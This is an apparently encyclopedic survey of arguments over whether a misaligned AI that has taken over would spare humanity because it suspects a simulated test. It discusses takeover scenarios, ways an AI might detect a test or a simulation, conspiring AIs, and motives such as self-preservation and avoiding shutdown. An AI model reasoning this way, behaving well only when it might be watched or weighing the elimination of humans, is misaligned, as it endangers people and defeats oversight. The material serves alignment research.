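One proposal makes measure proportional to the energy that a mind's computations use, so a mind simulated very efficiently would count for little. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) works through an example in which each simulated mind uses a millionth of the energy of a human brain. A billion such minds would together outweigh one real brain by a thousand to one. If there were only a thousand, the real brain would outweigh them by a thousand to one. It is less clear why energy should matter in this way, since replacing a computer with a more efficient one would make the mind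 running on it count for less.

Another proposal gives more weight to whatever takes less information to describe. Each extra bit halves the weight, so 20 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million. Picking out a simulated AI seems to take a longer description, which must specify the universe, the civilisation running the simulation, and the AI within the simulation. But picking out a real AI also requires finding one planet among an enormous number, and finding the planet with the simulators' computer might take no more information than finding Earth.

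The more serious version of this worry is that the simulators don't know exactly which AIs arise in real civilisations, so they have to guess. Take the case with two simulated takeovers for each real one, and suppose that only one in a thousand of the simulated worlds resembles a world that could have arisen naturally. An AI that recognised its own world as one of these would put the odds that it was real at 500 to 1. An AI that could not tell natural worlds from badly guessed ones would have no reason to change its 2/3 probability of being simulated.

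So the AI's estimate depends a good deal on whether it or the simulators know more about what real worlds are like. A newly powerful AI has seen one planet, and an old civilisation may have seen many, which favours the simulators. They could also make fewer mistakes by letting a simulated world develop from an early stage, although that would take more computing power. A related dispute about how to weigh the branches of a quantum universe matters most for promises of reward.

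### Whether physics rules simulations out

If nobody could run a convincing simulation, N would be zero and these considerations would not matter. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, comes close to concluding that nobody could. He starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A simulation that handles enough information must therefore use a great deal of energy.

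Vazza considers simulations of the whole visible universe, of Earth alone, and of Earth at the lowest resolution compatible with observations of high-energy neutrinos. In every case, he finds that the energy or power needed is either incompatible with physics or astronomically large. He concludes that a universe with the same properties as ours could not simulate ours, however advanced its technology, and that only a universe with very different physics could.

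That exception has attracted much of the criticism. In *Vazza Overstates Constraints on the Simulation* (2025), Cannon points out that Vazza can't know what is possible under other laws of physics. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary in the same journal. In their essay *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they grant that Vazza's work is technically impressive but deny that it addresses Bostrom's basic premise. Vazza (2026) replied on Mastodon that he stood by his view, and joked that the two sides could go on forever telling each other they had missed the point.

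The disagreement is largely about how much a simulation has to contain. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom assumed that simulators would fill in microscopic detail only where somebody was looking, and he estimated that simulating every human mind in history would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. At Landauer's limit and room temperature, the Sun's output is enough to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits every second, so energy is hardly a constraint on Bostrom's assumptions. *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View*, another response to Vazza, also suggests that a simulation could greatly reduce the computing required by computing events only as observers need them.

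A superintelligence can build better instruments than humans can and check more of a simulation's detail. Vazza's argument therefore has some force against a simulation that must keep fooling an AI as the AI grows, but much less against one that must fool a young AI for a few weeks.

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, make the stronger claim that simulating the universe is logically impossible. They suppose that a complete theory of physics would be a set of axioms from which an algorithm could derive everything else. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind, if it can express ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. They also cite Alfred Tarski's proof that such a system can't define truth for its own statements, and a result by Gregory Chaitin about the limits of proof for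 very complex statements. They infer that the universe must rest on something no algorithm can capture, and that it therefore isn't a simulation, since any simulation is an algorithm.

In *Provability vs. Execution*, a short paper written as an independent project, Redden (2025) replies that this confuses what a system can prove with what it can do. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. No algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually settle down. A computer can still run the game, because working out the next step doesn't require answering that question. To show that nobody could simulate the universe, one would have to show that how it changes from one moment to the next depends on solutions to problems no computer can solve, and Redden says there is no evidence that it does.

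Redden's reply seems right. Faizal and colleagues list real physical questions that no general algorithm can answer, such as whether a given quantum system has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. But these questions concern the long-run or large-scale behaviour of systems, and a simulation can run without answering them. Even if Faizal and colleagues' conclusion were true, it would rule out only a perfect copy of our physics. An AI could still be in an imperfect copy good enough to deceive it.

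*Constraints on the universe as a numerical simulation* (2014) explores what signs observers might see if the universe were simulated on a grid of points in space and time, like the grids physicists use in calculations about quarks. A superintelligence could look for these signs far more thoroughly than people can. If it found none, it could rule out simulations on a coarse grid, but not those that use a finer grid or another method.

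### Whether the AI could tell

Some AI researchers have hoped to make use of an AI's uncertainty about whether it is simulated. They would train it in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this several times. When the AI reached the real world, it might suspect another simulation and behave well in case its makers were still watching. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* tries for a similar effect with words alone. It includes messages meant to make an AI suspect that its benevolence is being tested in a simulation with an unknown number of levels.

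In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan for nested simulations. They argue that a superintelligence would notice differences between the real world and anything its makers could build.

- The real world contains far more computing power than it takes to run the AI, whereas a training environment usually contains much less.
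- It is large and detailed enough to explain where the AI came from. The laws of physics and a species of clever primates could plausibly produce an AI, but the laws of a computer game like Minecraft could not.
- It reacts to the AI in ways that are hard to fake. If a superintelligence makes a brilliant trade on the stock market, a billion human trades may follow within a day, all of them shaped by it. Developers could generate a billion dumb trades but would struggle to generate the right response to a move that was cleverer than anything they could think of.
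- Its basic laws are simple. A game world is full of arbitrary rules that make sense only if somebody designed them.

The AI could test whether the computing power it appears to have is real. It might use that power to factor a very large number, then make many of its later calculations depend on the answer. If the power were fake and the factors were wrong, errors would appear throughout its work. To prevent that, its developers would have to interfere with its thoughts and correct the result of every check, even as the AI became better at thinking of new ones. Developers who understood an AI's mind that well could probably have given it the right goals in the first place.

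These signs are good evidence against a simulation built by the AI's own makers, but much weaker evidence against one built by a civilisation far more advanced than the AI or its makers. Such a civilisation could give the AI all the computing power it asked for during a short test, simulate a world from early enough for its history to make sense, and run a separate mind for every trader in the stock market. The simplicity of our physical laws is also weak evidence against such a simulation, since simulators who wanted a realistic world could use the laws of their own.

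In *You can in fact bamboozle an unaligned AI*, Matolcsi expects ordinary computer simulations to be enough, because they would only have to fool a young AI. It would be just capable enough to take over the world and would not yet have had time to build successors with computers the size of Jupiter. If such simulations proved too hard, the simulators could set aside real planets, let life evolve there until it built an AI, and watch everything with tiny robots. The AI would be in the same position as a simulated one, because its behaviour would still be part of somebody else's test. The simulators might have to make do with a few such planets, since evolution on Earth took about four billion years to produce people. But the example that gives a credence of 2/3 requires only two, which a civilisation with billions of galaxies could easily spare.

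The more an AI builds, the more the simulators would have to compute if it were in an ordinary computer simulation. An AI that keeps expanding for centuries without noticing anything wrong therefore has reason to become more confident that its world is real. Running a convincing simulation of its own would also be some evidence of this if, as Harris expects, simulators shut down such attempts to protect themselves. Neither check would help an AI on one of Matolcsi's planets, where the physics and the computing power would both be real. It would find out that it was being watched only if its probes ran into the watchers or the watchers chose to tell it.

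## What simulators would want and which AIs would care

Even an AI that was almost certain its world was simulated would have no reason to spare humanity unless it expected the simulators to reward that choice with something it wanted.

### Anthropic capture and later versions of it

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes anthropic capture, in which an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation behaves in ways it expects the simulators to reward. He classed it as a form of capability control, meaning that it limits what an AI does rather than shaping its goals. It can work even if there are no simulators, as long as the AI thinks they might well exist and has some idea of what they would reward.

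In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin tries to supply that idea. He writes mainly for what he calls a Young AI, one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent, and offers it about 40 arguments for keeping humans alive. Most follow the pattern of Pascal's wager, which holds that belief in God is a sensible bet because a believer may gain everything and risks little. Turchin suggests that the AI spend a millionth of its resources on imitating a benevolent AI. If it controlled a galaxy, humanity's share would be the energy of about 100,000 stars. He calls the message a last line of defence and guesses that publishing it improves humanity's chance of survival by about 1 per cent.

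Turchin gives several reasons why simulators would test for benevolence in particular. Developers would want to check an AI before releasing it, and an AI that improves itself would want to check its successors and would probably shut down a new version that turned on its creator. A friendly AI might also simulate many hostile AIs to deter real ones. Turchin adds that simulators can test for sincere benevolence only if the AI isn't sure it is in a test, so the AI should expect to find hints but never proof. This makes his hypothesis hard to refute, because it predicts that the AI will find little evidence of a test.

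The 2024 forum post *Alignment by default* reduces the argument to a comparison between the sunlight an AI would give up by sparing Earth's share, about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, and the probability that the AI is in a simulation meant to test whether it would spare its makers. The writer thinks the AI would put this probability much higher than 4.5 in ten billion. The writer also claims that the AI would refuse to lower it even if it found evidence that its world was real. Simulators could not trust an AI that would change its mind on such evidence, because it would find some as soon as they released it into the real world.

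This second claim confuses what an AI believes with what it has committed itself to do. An AI can become sure that its world is real and still carry out a plan it adopted earlier. Having such a plan could earn it a reward if the simulators can read its reasoning, since they would see whether it intended to turn on humans later. But an AI that followed causal decision theory and had not committed itself to the plan would drop it once it was sure its world was real.

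*A neglected alignment strategy*, which a mathematics teacher in Sydney posted under a pen name in January 2026, predicts that sufficiently intelligent AIs will align themselves. If the AI is in a test, it survives if it cooperates, and its makers terminate it if it defects. If its world is real, cooperating leads to stable coexistence and defecting leads to conflict. Cooperating is better in both cases, so the AI doesn't need to know which one it is in. But the second case assumes that humans can still fight back. An AI that has already taken control faces no conflict and saves resources by getting rid of humans, so it would have to weigh the two cases against each other.

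The same post answers the objection that several AIs might conspire to escape together. Any fellow conspirator could be working for the simulators, and a larger group is more likely to include at least one informer. If each AI had an independent 5 per cent chance of being an informer, a group of 50 would have a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one. Copies of a single model are not independent, though, and AIs that could inspect each other's code would have less reason to be suspicious.

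The teacher also makes predictions whose failure could count against the theory. By 2027, leading models should flag more than 15 per cent of their high-stakes outputs as possibly misaligned when nobody is supervising them, and in experiments with several agents the more capable ones should defect less often. The theory fails if deception and power-seeking rise steadily with capability and the models give no sign of being open about it. If the predictions come true, they would support the theory less strongly than their failure would count against it, because developers train models to flag problems and cooperate, which could produce the same results without any reasoning about simulations.

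### Whether simulators want humans spared

The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, so a person who bets on a god who rewards belief may face one who punishes it. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Shoggoth*, a post that applies the wager directly to AI, acknowledges that possible religions could have gods with different demands. Similarly, an AI that tries to please its simulators may face ones who punish what it expected them to reward.

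A reader of *Alignment by default* listed other things simulators might be testing, such as how well the AI designs solar collectors, how faithfully it pursues its own goal, or whether it is willing to kill its makers. The writer countered with tests that an AI could pass without harming anyone, such as reaching its goals unnoticed. The reader replied that an AI could reach its goals unnoticed and also kill everyone. Human survival is a particular outcome, and few tests designed for other purposes would require it. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares makes the more general point that an agent's best choice depends on all the situations it thinks it might face, weighted by how much it could gain in each.

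The writer then revised the argument. Hardly anyone would run a simulation to reward killing people for its own sake. In most tests that an AI could pass by wiping out humanity, the deaths would be a side effect that it could avoid by giving up little.

If the simulators are scoring the AI's solar collectors, leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight lowers its score by less than a billionth. The AI can do well in their test and still satisfy any simulators who want humans spared. The main exception is a contest that rewards only the best of many AIs, where that tiny loss could forfeit the whole prize in a near tie. The credence t in simulators who reward the opposite should therefore include only those who would withhold most of the reward from an AI because it spared people.

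Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes teaching AIs an answer to the question of what simulators want. He draws on research suggesting that people with psychopathic traits behave better if they believe in an all-seeing judge, and he wants to give AIs an equivalent belief, which he calls Simulation Theology. In this worldview, our universe is a simulation that prepares human minds for distant missions on which they will have to act alone, much as engineers train robots in simulated worlds before giving them physical bodies. If an AI harmed humanity, the simulation would become pointless, so the simulator would shut it down and the AI would cease to exist.

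Habdank offers this as a hypothesis to be tested and concedes that it depends on humanity being the purpose of the simulation. Otherwise, an AI could wipe people out without risking termination. He argues that humans are the purpose by analogy with robot training, but the analogy would work just as well if the simulator were training AIs and humans were part of the training environment. A superintelligence could also work out that its makers had taught it this story to make it safer, which is no evidence that the story is true.

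In *Our Reality*, Miller and Turchin (2025) describe a simulator with quite different interests, a paperclip maximiser, which they suggest is probably running our world. As it expands through space, it may meet superintelligences built by other species. It would like to know in advance what they will want, so that it can decide how many resources to put into weapons and which rivals it might trade with. It therefore simulates many evolved species until they build a superintelligence, and records what kind they produce. Miller and Turchin think this would explain why we seem to live just before the most important event in history, and why the simulator allows so much suffering.

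Such a simulator would have little reason to reward an AI for sparing humans or for killing them, since either reward could distort the behaviour the simulator wanted to observe. Miller and Turchin also predict that the simulation will end or reset once humans lose control to a superintelligence, partly because running a real one could be dangerous. An AI that took over in this kind of simulation would soon disappear, however it treated people. If it was still running long after taking over, it could infer that it was probably not in one.

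They admit that the whole idea may be wrong, because superintelligences might be able to predict one another without simulations, or be too far apart to ever meet. A reader objected that an AI that shared its makers' values would want the same information about its rivals, so the proposed motive doesn't show that the simulator is a paperclip maximiser. Still, their suggestion shows that someone could have a good reason to simulate Earth without being interested in rewarding anybody.

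### Who would bother to simulate Earth

Defenders of the friendlier view can reply that the people most likely to simulate Earth are humanity's descendants, or those of a similar species. A simulation is usually more useful if it resembles something real, and they would be studying a history like their own. They would also owe their existence to an AI that had not killed their ancestors, so they would probably want other AIs to show the same restraint.

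The contents of a simulation are some evidence about its makers, just as a model railway suggests that its owner likes trains. The sceptical reader of *Alignment by default* therefore went too far in arguing that what simulated humans want is no evidence of what the simulators want. But simulators can be interested in humans without wishing them well, and an AI that killed its makers also has a history like Earth's.

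In the earlier example, half of all civilisations keep control of their AI and simulate two takeovers each, so an AI that has just taken over has a credence of 2/3 that it is in a simulation. If the victorious AIs also run two simulations each, then for every real takeover there are two simulations run by surviving civilisations and two run by AIs. The AI's credence that it is in a simulation rises to 4/5, but its credence that a surviving civilisation is running the simulation falls to 2/5.

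Still, the two groups have different motives. A civilisation that kept control of its AI has an obvious reason to reward AIs that spare their makers, because it wants real AIs to do the same. An AI that killed its makers gains little by rewarding other AIs for killing theirs. It might prefer ruthless allies, or want to discourage AIs from taking orders from weaker species, but these motives seem more far-fetched. An AI could therefore reasonably think that s is larger than t. Both may be small, since a historian, a game designer or a military planner might run simulations and reward neither choice.

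### How a small opposite credence can cancel the reward

It could be enough for s to be slightly larger than t, because an AI would give up so little by sparing humanity. *Alignment by default* puts the loss at 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. If both kinds of simulator offer a reward worth the Sun's entire output, the AI does better by sparing humanity as long as s exceeds t by more than about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

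The two kinds of simulators might not offer the same amount, however. Suppose the AI sees a one-in-a-million chance of simulators who would give it one Sun for sparing humanity. Its expected gain is a millionth of a Sun, more than 2,000 times what it expects to lose by sparing humanity. Now suppose it also sees a one-in-a-billion chance of simulators who would give a thousand Suns to an AI that wiped out its makers. It would give up that reward by sparing humanity, and the reward's expected value is also a millionth of a Sun. The two rewards cancel out, leaving only what the AI would lose by sparing humanity, so it does not spare anyone, even though it thinks friendly simulators are a thousand times more likely.

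Simulators can't promise more than they own, but an AI inside a simulation doesn't know how much that is. The outside universe might be much larger than this one or have different physics. Because sparing humanity would take few resources, the AI's choice depends on a guess about which unseen simulators would offer more, and a small change in that guess could reverse the choice.

### How hostile simulators could steer an AI

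If imagined simulators can persuade an AI to spare people, they can persuade it to do other things too. AI researchers have discussed this danger mainly in connection with the Solomonoff prior, a theoretical rule for assigning probabilities before seeing any evidence. The rule gives some weight to every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, and halves that weight for each extra bit of program length, as the earlier proposal for weighting copies does. Predictions come from comparing the total weight of the programs that lead to each possible outcome.

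Christiano argued that this prior is malign, meaning that it could favour predictions chosen by someone with their own agenda. Some of the short programs describe simple universes where intelligent beings might evolve. Those beings could simulate the situation of someone using the prior to make an important decision. They would match that person's observations exactly up to the moment of decision, then continue the simulation in whatever way suited them. If their simulation had enough weight, its false continuation would dominate the prediction.

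The essay *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case* shows that the danger doesn't depend on the Solomonoff prior. Its example is an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions and always tries to predict accurately. Humanity is in a dispute with an alien civilisation and asks the oracle whether humanity's president will be happier, ten years later, with a decision to go to war or to give in. By any ordinary calculation, war is the better choice. But the oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation, because simulating only the oracle and its observations would take very little compute. The most likely reason for anyone to run such a simulation is to influence the answers of real oracles.

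The oracle then judges that the aliens' values are more common in the universe than humanity's, so it expects the simulators to side with the aliens. Such simulators would show it a disappointed president if it recommended war and a satisfied one if it recommended surrender. It therefore predicts that surrender will turn out better, even though it is neither hostile to humans nor hoping for a reward. In base reality, humanity gives up territory for no reason.

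The same reasoning could influence a superintelligence deciding whether to spare humanity. Simulators might disagree about humans, but the essay points out that they would all like power to pass to an AI that estimates what the various possible simulators want and serves those wishes.

Turchin sees a similar risk in his own message. An AI that was loyal to its makers might conclude that it was in a simulation and transfer its loyalty to imaginary creators with worse intentions. He tells any AI that is truly benevolent, and knows it, to ignore what he has written, but this doesn't help a benevolent AI that is unsure of its own motives. Encouraging AIs to think about simulators might therefore restrain a bad one, but could also make a well-behaved one more dangerous. According to the essay, the problem probably won't matter for some time, because a truthful oracle is hard to build and dangerous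 to rely on for more ordinary reasons.

### Four kinds of goal

Even if an AI were sure that its simulators wanted humans spared, they would still have to offer it something it valued. Suppose an AI has taken control and sees a 1 per cent chance that it is in a simulation whose simulators want humans spared, and no chance that it is in one whose simulators want the opposite. If it spares humanity, the simulators will let it keep running and give it one galaxy in base reality; otherwise they will switch it off. Suppose also that preserving Earth means giving up a billionth of what the AI could reach in base reality, the upper end of Greenblatt's estimate, or about 20 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies.

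| What the AI wants | Expected gain from sparing humanity | Expected loss from sparing humanity | Does it spare humanity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many real resources as possible | 0.01 of a galaxy | 19.8 galaxies | No |
| Enough real resources for a task that needs one star | 1 percentage point more chance of finishing the task | Any added risk that humans ruin the task | Yes, if that risk is below about 1 per cent |
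| To go on running | 1 percentage point less chance that the simulators switch it off | Any added risk that humans switch it off | Yes, if that risk is below about 1 per cent |
| The best results in base reality, on the assumption that it is there | Nothing | 20 galaxies | No |

An AI with a linear goal for real resources, like the paperclip maximiser, is hard to bargain with. It places no value on simulated paperclips, and it doesn't mind if the simulators switch it off, because a simulated AI was never going to make any real ones. Only a reward in base reality counts. If the AI's credence that it is in a simulation is 1 per cent, that reward would have to exceed 1,980 galaxies. If its credence were 2/3, ten galaxies would be enough. The earlier bargain of ten planets for one works at moderate credences only if the AI loses nothing but the planet itself.

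*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* goes further and recommends acting more or less as if one were in base reality, even if one probably isn't. Someone in base reality may influence the future of a large part of the universe, while someone in a small simulation influences only what the simulators have provided. The writer thinks it quite likely that a message of thanks will appear in the sky when the essay is finished, just before the simulation ends, but would still turn down a $100 bet on it, because the winnings would be useless to someone about to disappear.

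A footnote to the essay allows for simulations that are enormous, or whose inhabitants can earn rewards in base reality, the universe outside the simulation. The writer expects this to make little difference, because good decisions matter even more in base reality. But the writer is comparing the total stakes in each world, and sparing humanity risks only a tiny part of the AI's real resources. A reward can outweigh that risk without being anywhere near as large as the universe. An AI with a linear goal therefore has no general reason to ignore simulators who offer rewards in base reality, though it should ignore those who don't.

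An AI with a bounded goal is much easier to persuade. It can finish its task in base reality whether or not it leaves people alone, but in the simulation it gets what it needs only if it spares them. Sparing them therefore protects it in case it is being simulated, and the only risk it takes is whatever danger humans still pose. But hostile simulators could persuade this AI just as easily. If it thought they were even slightly more likely than simulators who want humans spared, it would kill everyone in return for a single star, since it has almost nothing to lose in base reality either way.

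Simulators can most directly influence an AI that only wants to survive, or only wants a high reward signal like those that developers use in training. They completely control its survival and its reward signal, so they don't have to give it anything in base reality. Habdank and *A neglected alignment strategy* both assume an AI of this kind. The wager in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Shoggoth* offers an aligned AI a chance of being simulated again. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, values survival only as a means of making paperclips, so it would gain nothing from another simulated life.

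It also matters whether a survival-minded AI cares how long it lives. It might last trillions of years in base reality but only weeks in a test. An AI that wanted as many years as possible would care much more about small dangers in base reality than about the end of a short test, unless the simulators promised it a very long life afterwards. In the world Miller and Turchin describe, the simulation would end when the AI took control, so such an AI would have a reason to delay. One of their readers similarly suggested that humans pause AI development to keep the simulator waiting. Neither plan would give the AI any reason to spare people once it had taken over.

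The last kind of AI acts as if it were in base reality and gives simulations no weight. Another reader of *Our Reality* defends this attitude, arguing that an agent's reality is whatever it should care about, and that the existence of many copies of it elsewhere doesn't mean their surroundings should influence its choices. No simulator could bribe or threaten such an AI, so it would be safe from the trap that catches the oracle, but anthropic capture could never restrain it either. Developers might well choose this design to protect an AI from hostile simulators, but they would give up any hope that friendly simulators could save them if the AI's other goals were wrong.

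### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

Many of these arguments depend on an AI changing its behaviour because of something it considers very unlikely. A commenter on *Alignment by default* warns against relying on this and compares it to Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger with no evidence promises an astronomical reward in return for a small payment. A person who multiplies every payoff by its probability may feel obliged to pay, because the stranger can always promise more.

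The commenter adds that an AI would have to weigh the tiny chance of being in a test against other tiny chances, such as humans building a rival or, if the AI starts more slowly, meeting aliens or being hit by a nearby supernova. These dangers shrink if the AI can quickly take complete control of the solar system, so a more powerful AI might be more likely to spare people. Another reader agrees that an AI would let humans live if it saw even a 1-in-100,000 chance that killing them would lead to something really bad for it. But this reader puts the probability that an AI would see such a chance at only about 3 per cent, and most of that comes from considerations unrelated to tests.

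Infinite stakes make this problem worse. *The Simulation Gambit*, a companion to *A neglected alignment strategy*, claims that any chance that a fellow conspirator is part of a test makes the penalty for defecting infinite. By the same logic, any chance of a simulator who infinitely punishes cooperation makes the penalty for cooperating infinite too. Both options would then be equally and infinitely bad, and the AI would have no way to choose between them.

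An AI might avoid these problems by ignoring every probability below some cut-off. The cut-off would be arbitrary, but it wouldn't necessarily be bad for humans. With a cut-off of one in ten million, the AI in the calculation with the thousand Suns would ignore the hostile simulators but not the friendly ones, so it would spare humanity. With a cut-off of one in a thousand, it would ignore both and decide based on what it would give up by sparing humanity.

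In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin responds to the objection that an AI could ignore unlikely payoffs by arguing that some of his probabilities are large. He thinks that if Bostrom's reasoning is right, the chance of being in a simulation is probably above 50 per cent and perhaps above 99 per cent. But only part of that probability comes from simulations that reward sparing humans.

The other objection is that small chances on each side may cancel out. Turchin answers that killing humanity is irreversible, while an AI that waits can change its mind later. He adds that leaving people alone might take fewer resources than working out whether the AI is in a simulation. This gives an uncertain AI a reason to wait, provided it expects to learn something about the simulators and can keep humans from becoming a threat in the meantime. But it could also keep its options open by scanning everyone's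 brain, storing the data and using the Earth for something else. One of Turchin's own fallback requests to an AI is to kill people "in reversible way".

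## Promises to reward an AI that spares its makers

People alive today could promise that, if humanity ever builds a superintelligence safely, their descendants will simulate misaligned AIs and reward the ones that spare their makers. An AI that knew of the promise would find it easier to work out what its simulators want, because it could expect at least one kind of simulator to have a definite motive.

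### Deterrence, and Soares's case against it

Matolcsi traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who in 2007 proposed on SL4, an early online forum, that humans deter a hostile AI by promising to simulate it later. The AI could not be sure it wasn't already in one of the promised simulations, so it would have a reason to behave. The objection is that the AI could first commit to ignoring threats, in which case humans would gain nothing by carrying theirs out.

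In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares argues against several later schemes of this kind. In one, humans ask the AI for half of everything it could reach. They promise to use their half to run many copies of the AI, and to reward copies that cooperate with 1 per cent of the total. The AI is supposed to conclude that it is probably one of the copies. But if it takes everything, the humans cannot run any copies, and it ends up with 100 per cent. If it cooperates, it keeps 50 per cent and receives another 1 per cent as a reward, so it ends up with 51 per cent. It therefore takes everything, however many copies the humans meant to run, because they could only reward it with part of what it had given them.

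People might have more success with an AI that cares only about its own experiences, such as its reward signal. If humanity survives in a small fraction of possible worlds, the survivors could run vast numbers of copies of the AI and give no reward to those that betray their makers. Soares calls this a threat in the technical sense, because the survivors would spend resources to make the AI worse off in the hope of changing its behaviour. An agent that gives in to threats attracts more of them, so he expects a logical reasoner to refuse as a matter of policy. If it does, anyone who makes the threat only because it might work has no reason to carry it out.

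Some people might carry out the threat anyway. Soares doubts this would help, because an AI that gave in to stubborn people would encourage others to become stubborn. He offers this as a strong guess about the agents an AI is likely to meet. A causal reasoner has no policy of refusing and might give in, but it would be just as vulnerable to threats from everyone else.

Soares also considers people who ask for only one star system, which he estimates is about 2⁻⁷⁵ of the reachable resources. This fits Ord's estimate of 10²¹ to 10²³ stars, since 2⁷⁵ is about 4 × 10²². If humans release an AI from confinement in return for a promise of one star, the AI gains all of these resources from its release and would lose 2⁻⁷⁵ of them by keeping the promise. It should therefore keep the promise if it thinks there is more than a 2⁻⁷⁵ chance that its release depended on whether it would do so.

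Soares thinks this condition would fail, even though it seems easy to meet. A probability of 2⁻⁷⁵ is the chance of 75 heads in a row. He argues that a superintelligence willing to spend a star's worth of resources on studying its makers could conclude that the chance they had ever looked at the relevant part of its mind was that small. People who could inspect an AI well enough to rely on its promise could probably have built an aligned one instead.

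### Matolcsi's proposal

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* answers Soares by asking for much less and finding the payment elsewhere. The payers are people in worlds where humanity solved alignment in the ordinary way. Matolcsi suggests that they, or a small minority of them, do the following:

1. Simulate many societies that are about to build a superintelligence, convincingly enough to fool a young AI.
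2. Wait until a misaligned AI takes over in one of the simulations.
3. See whether it prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leaves people unharmed.
4. See whether it then rewrites its own code so that it will never harm humans, and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years.
5. If it does, reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in base reality, on condition that it doesn't torture anyone there.

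The AI has to make itself unable to harm humans before it can find out whether it is in a simulation, because a causal reasoner that already knew its world was real would have no reason to do so. The simulators therefore withhold the promised planets from any AI that starts testing its surroundings too early. An AI in base reality that follows the same plan can later conquer the universe and become sure that it is not in a simulation, but by then it can no longer harm the people on Earth.

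The AI may find it hard to rewrite its own goals reliably, because it would in effect have to solve the alignment problem for itself. Matolcsi would give it as much time as it needs, since a careful AI would take that time anyway.

The payment depends on how the AI treats people:

| What the simulated AI does | What Matolcsi would give it |
|---|---|
| Leaves humans alive and free | 10 planets, less a deduction for each person killed in the takeover |
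| Also improves Earth in ways that its inhabitants accept and the simulators approve of | Up to 10 more planets |
| Permanently leaves only some humans alive and free | 2 planets |
| Kills everyone but runs conscious copies of their brains | 2 planets |
| Harms people needlessly, or tests its world before binding itself | At best, a computer to go on running on |

Soares argued that humans couldn't say what they wanted, because an AI doesn't plan in English and would need an exact specification in its own terms. Matolcsi thinks this matters less when people ask only to be left alone. The AI has to predict what the simulators would approve of, which is like predicting what would earn a reward in training, except that it has never met the simulators. He published the proposal partly so that a future AI might read it and conclude that civilisations like ours make such plans.

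He would ask more of an AI that wanted only to survive or to finish a limited task. The simulators would guarantee what it wanted if it handed power to a successor aligned with humanity, which could have instructions to protect the old AI. It would have a 50 per cent chance of survival if it merely spared people, and at most 25 per cent if it harmed them unnecessarily. An AI that chose not to scheme and let its developers correct its goals would get at least as good a reward as one that took over and then gave power back, because otherwise the promised rewards would encourage takeovers.

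### Whether it is an offer or a threat

Matolcsi insists that he is making an offer rather than a threat. One test is whether the AI would prefer that humans had never thought of the scheme. A paperclip maximiser would be glad that they had, because successful humans would give it real planets that they would otherwise have used for something else. An AI that refused would lose nothing it would have had without the simulation. Its policy of refusing threats therefore gives it no reason to refuse the planets.

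The answer is less clear for an AI that wants to survive. Take the earlier example with two simulated takeovers for every real one, and suppose that the AI would certainly survive in base reality. If it harms people and the simulators keep a quarter of such AIs running, the simulations lower its chance of survival from 100 per cent to 50 per cent (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4). An AI that cared about this chance would wish that nobody had run the simulations, and would have grounds for treating them as a threat. An AI that cared about how many copies of it survived would see them differently, because they raise the expected number from 1 to 1.5.

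In the comments on the post, Soares says that schemes targeting an AI's experiences, counted across all its copies, are threats that a sane reasoner ignores. Matolcsi wants every AI to benefit from having existed, partly so that nobody can call the plan a threat and partly because he thinks simulators owe this to anything they create. He thinks they owe it to simulated people too, though he would prefer to use outside actors or characters who aren't conscious. If an AI could detect those, he would use conscious people and give them an afterlife good enough to make them grateful for having lived.

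### A trade between worlds

Without the simulations, the proposal is an acausal trade. People in worlds that solve alignment give planets to AIs whose goals they don't share, and in return, AIs in worlds that fail to solve it give up a little to leave people alive.

For a logical reasoner with a linear goal, only the total reward matters. If a fraction p of worlds solve alignment, and each gives P to AIs that would spare humanity, such AIs gain on average when p × P exceeds (1 − p) × c, where c is again what an AI gives up by sparing humanity. In the table, c is 20 of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, as before, and worlds that solve alignment are assumed to be as large as those that don't.

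| Fraction of worlds that solve alignment | Least that each must pay | Fraction of its galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 20 galaxies | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 100 | 1,980 galaxies | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 20 million galaxies | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 20 billion galaxies | All of them |

A thousand simulations that each reward this AI with two galaxies are worth the same to it as one that rewards it with two thousand. Soares therefore says the number of simulations makes no difference, and another reader calls the simulations a distraction. Matolcsi agrees about AIs of this kind but doubts that the first AI to take over will be one. It might be a causal reasoner, which only the simulations could influence. Running many simulations would take few resources compared with the rewards, so he would run them to influence both kinds of AI.

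The trade also needs accurate predictions. Greenblatt points out in the same discussion that an AI would have to give up the most during the takeover and just after it, when it might not yet be good at predicting distant civilisations. If people in successful worlds know that its early choices can't depend on what they do, they have no reason to reward those choices.

Soares had also raised the problem that misaligned AIs will want many different things. One might want paperclips and another giant gold obelisks, and the survivors would have trouble guessing which AI had killed people elsewhere. A reader of Matolcsi's post argued that if it takes 100 bits to specify an AI's goal, there are about 10³⁰ possible goals, far too many for one civilisation to reward.

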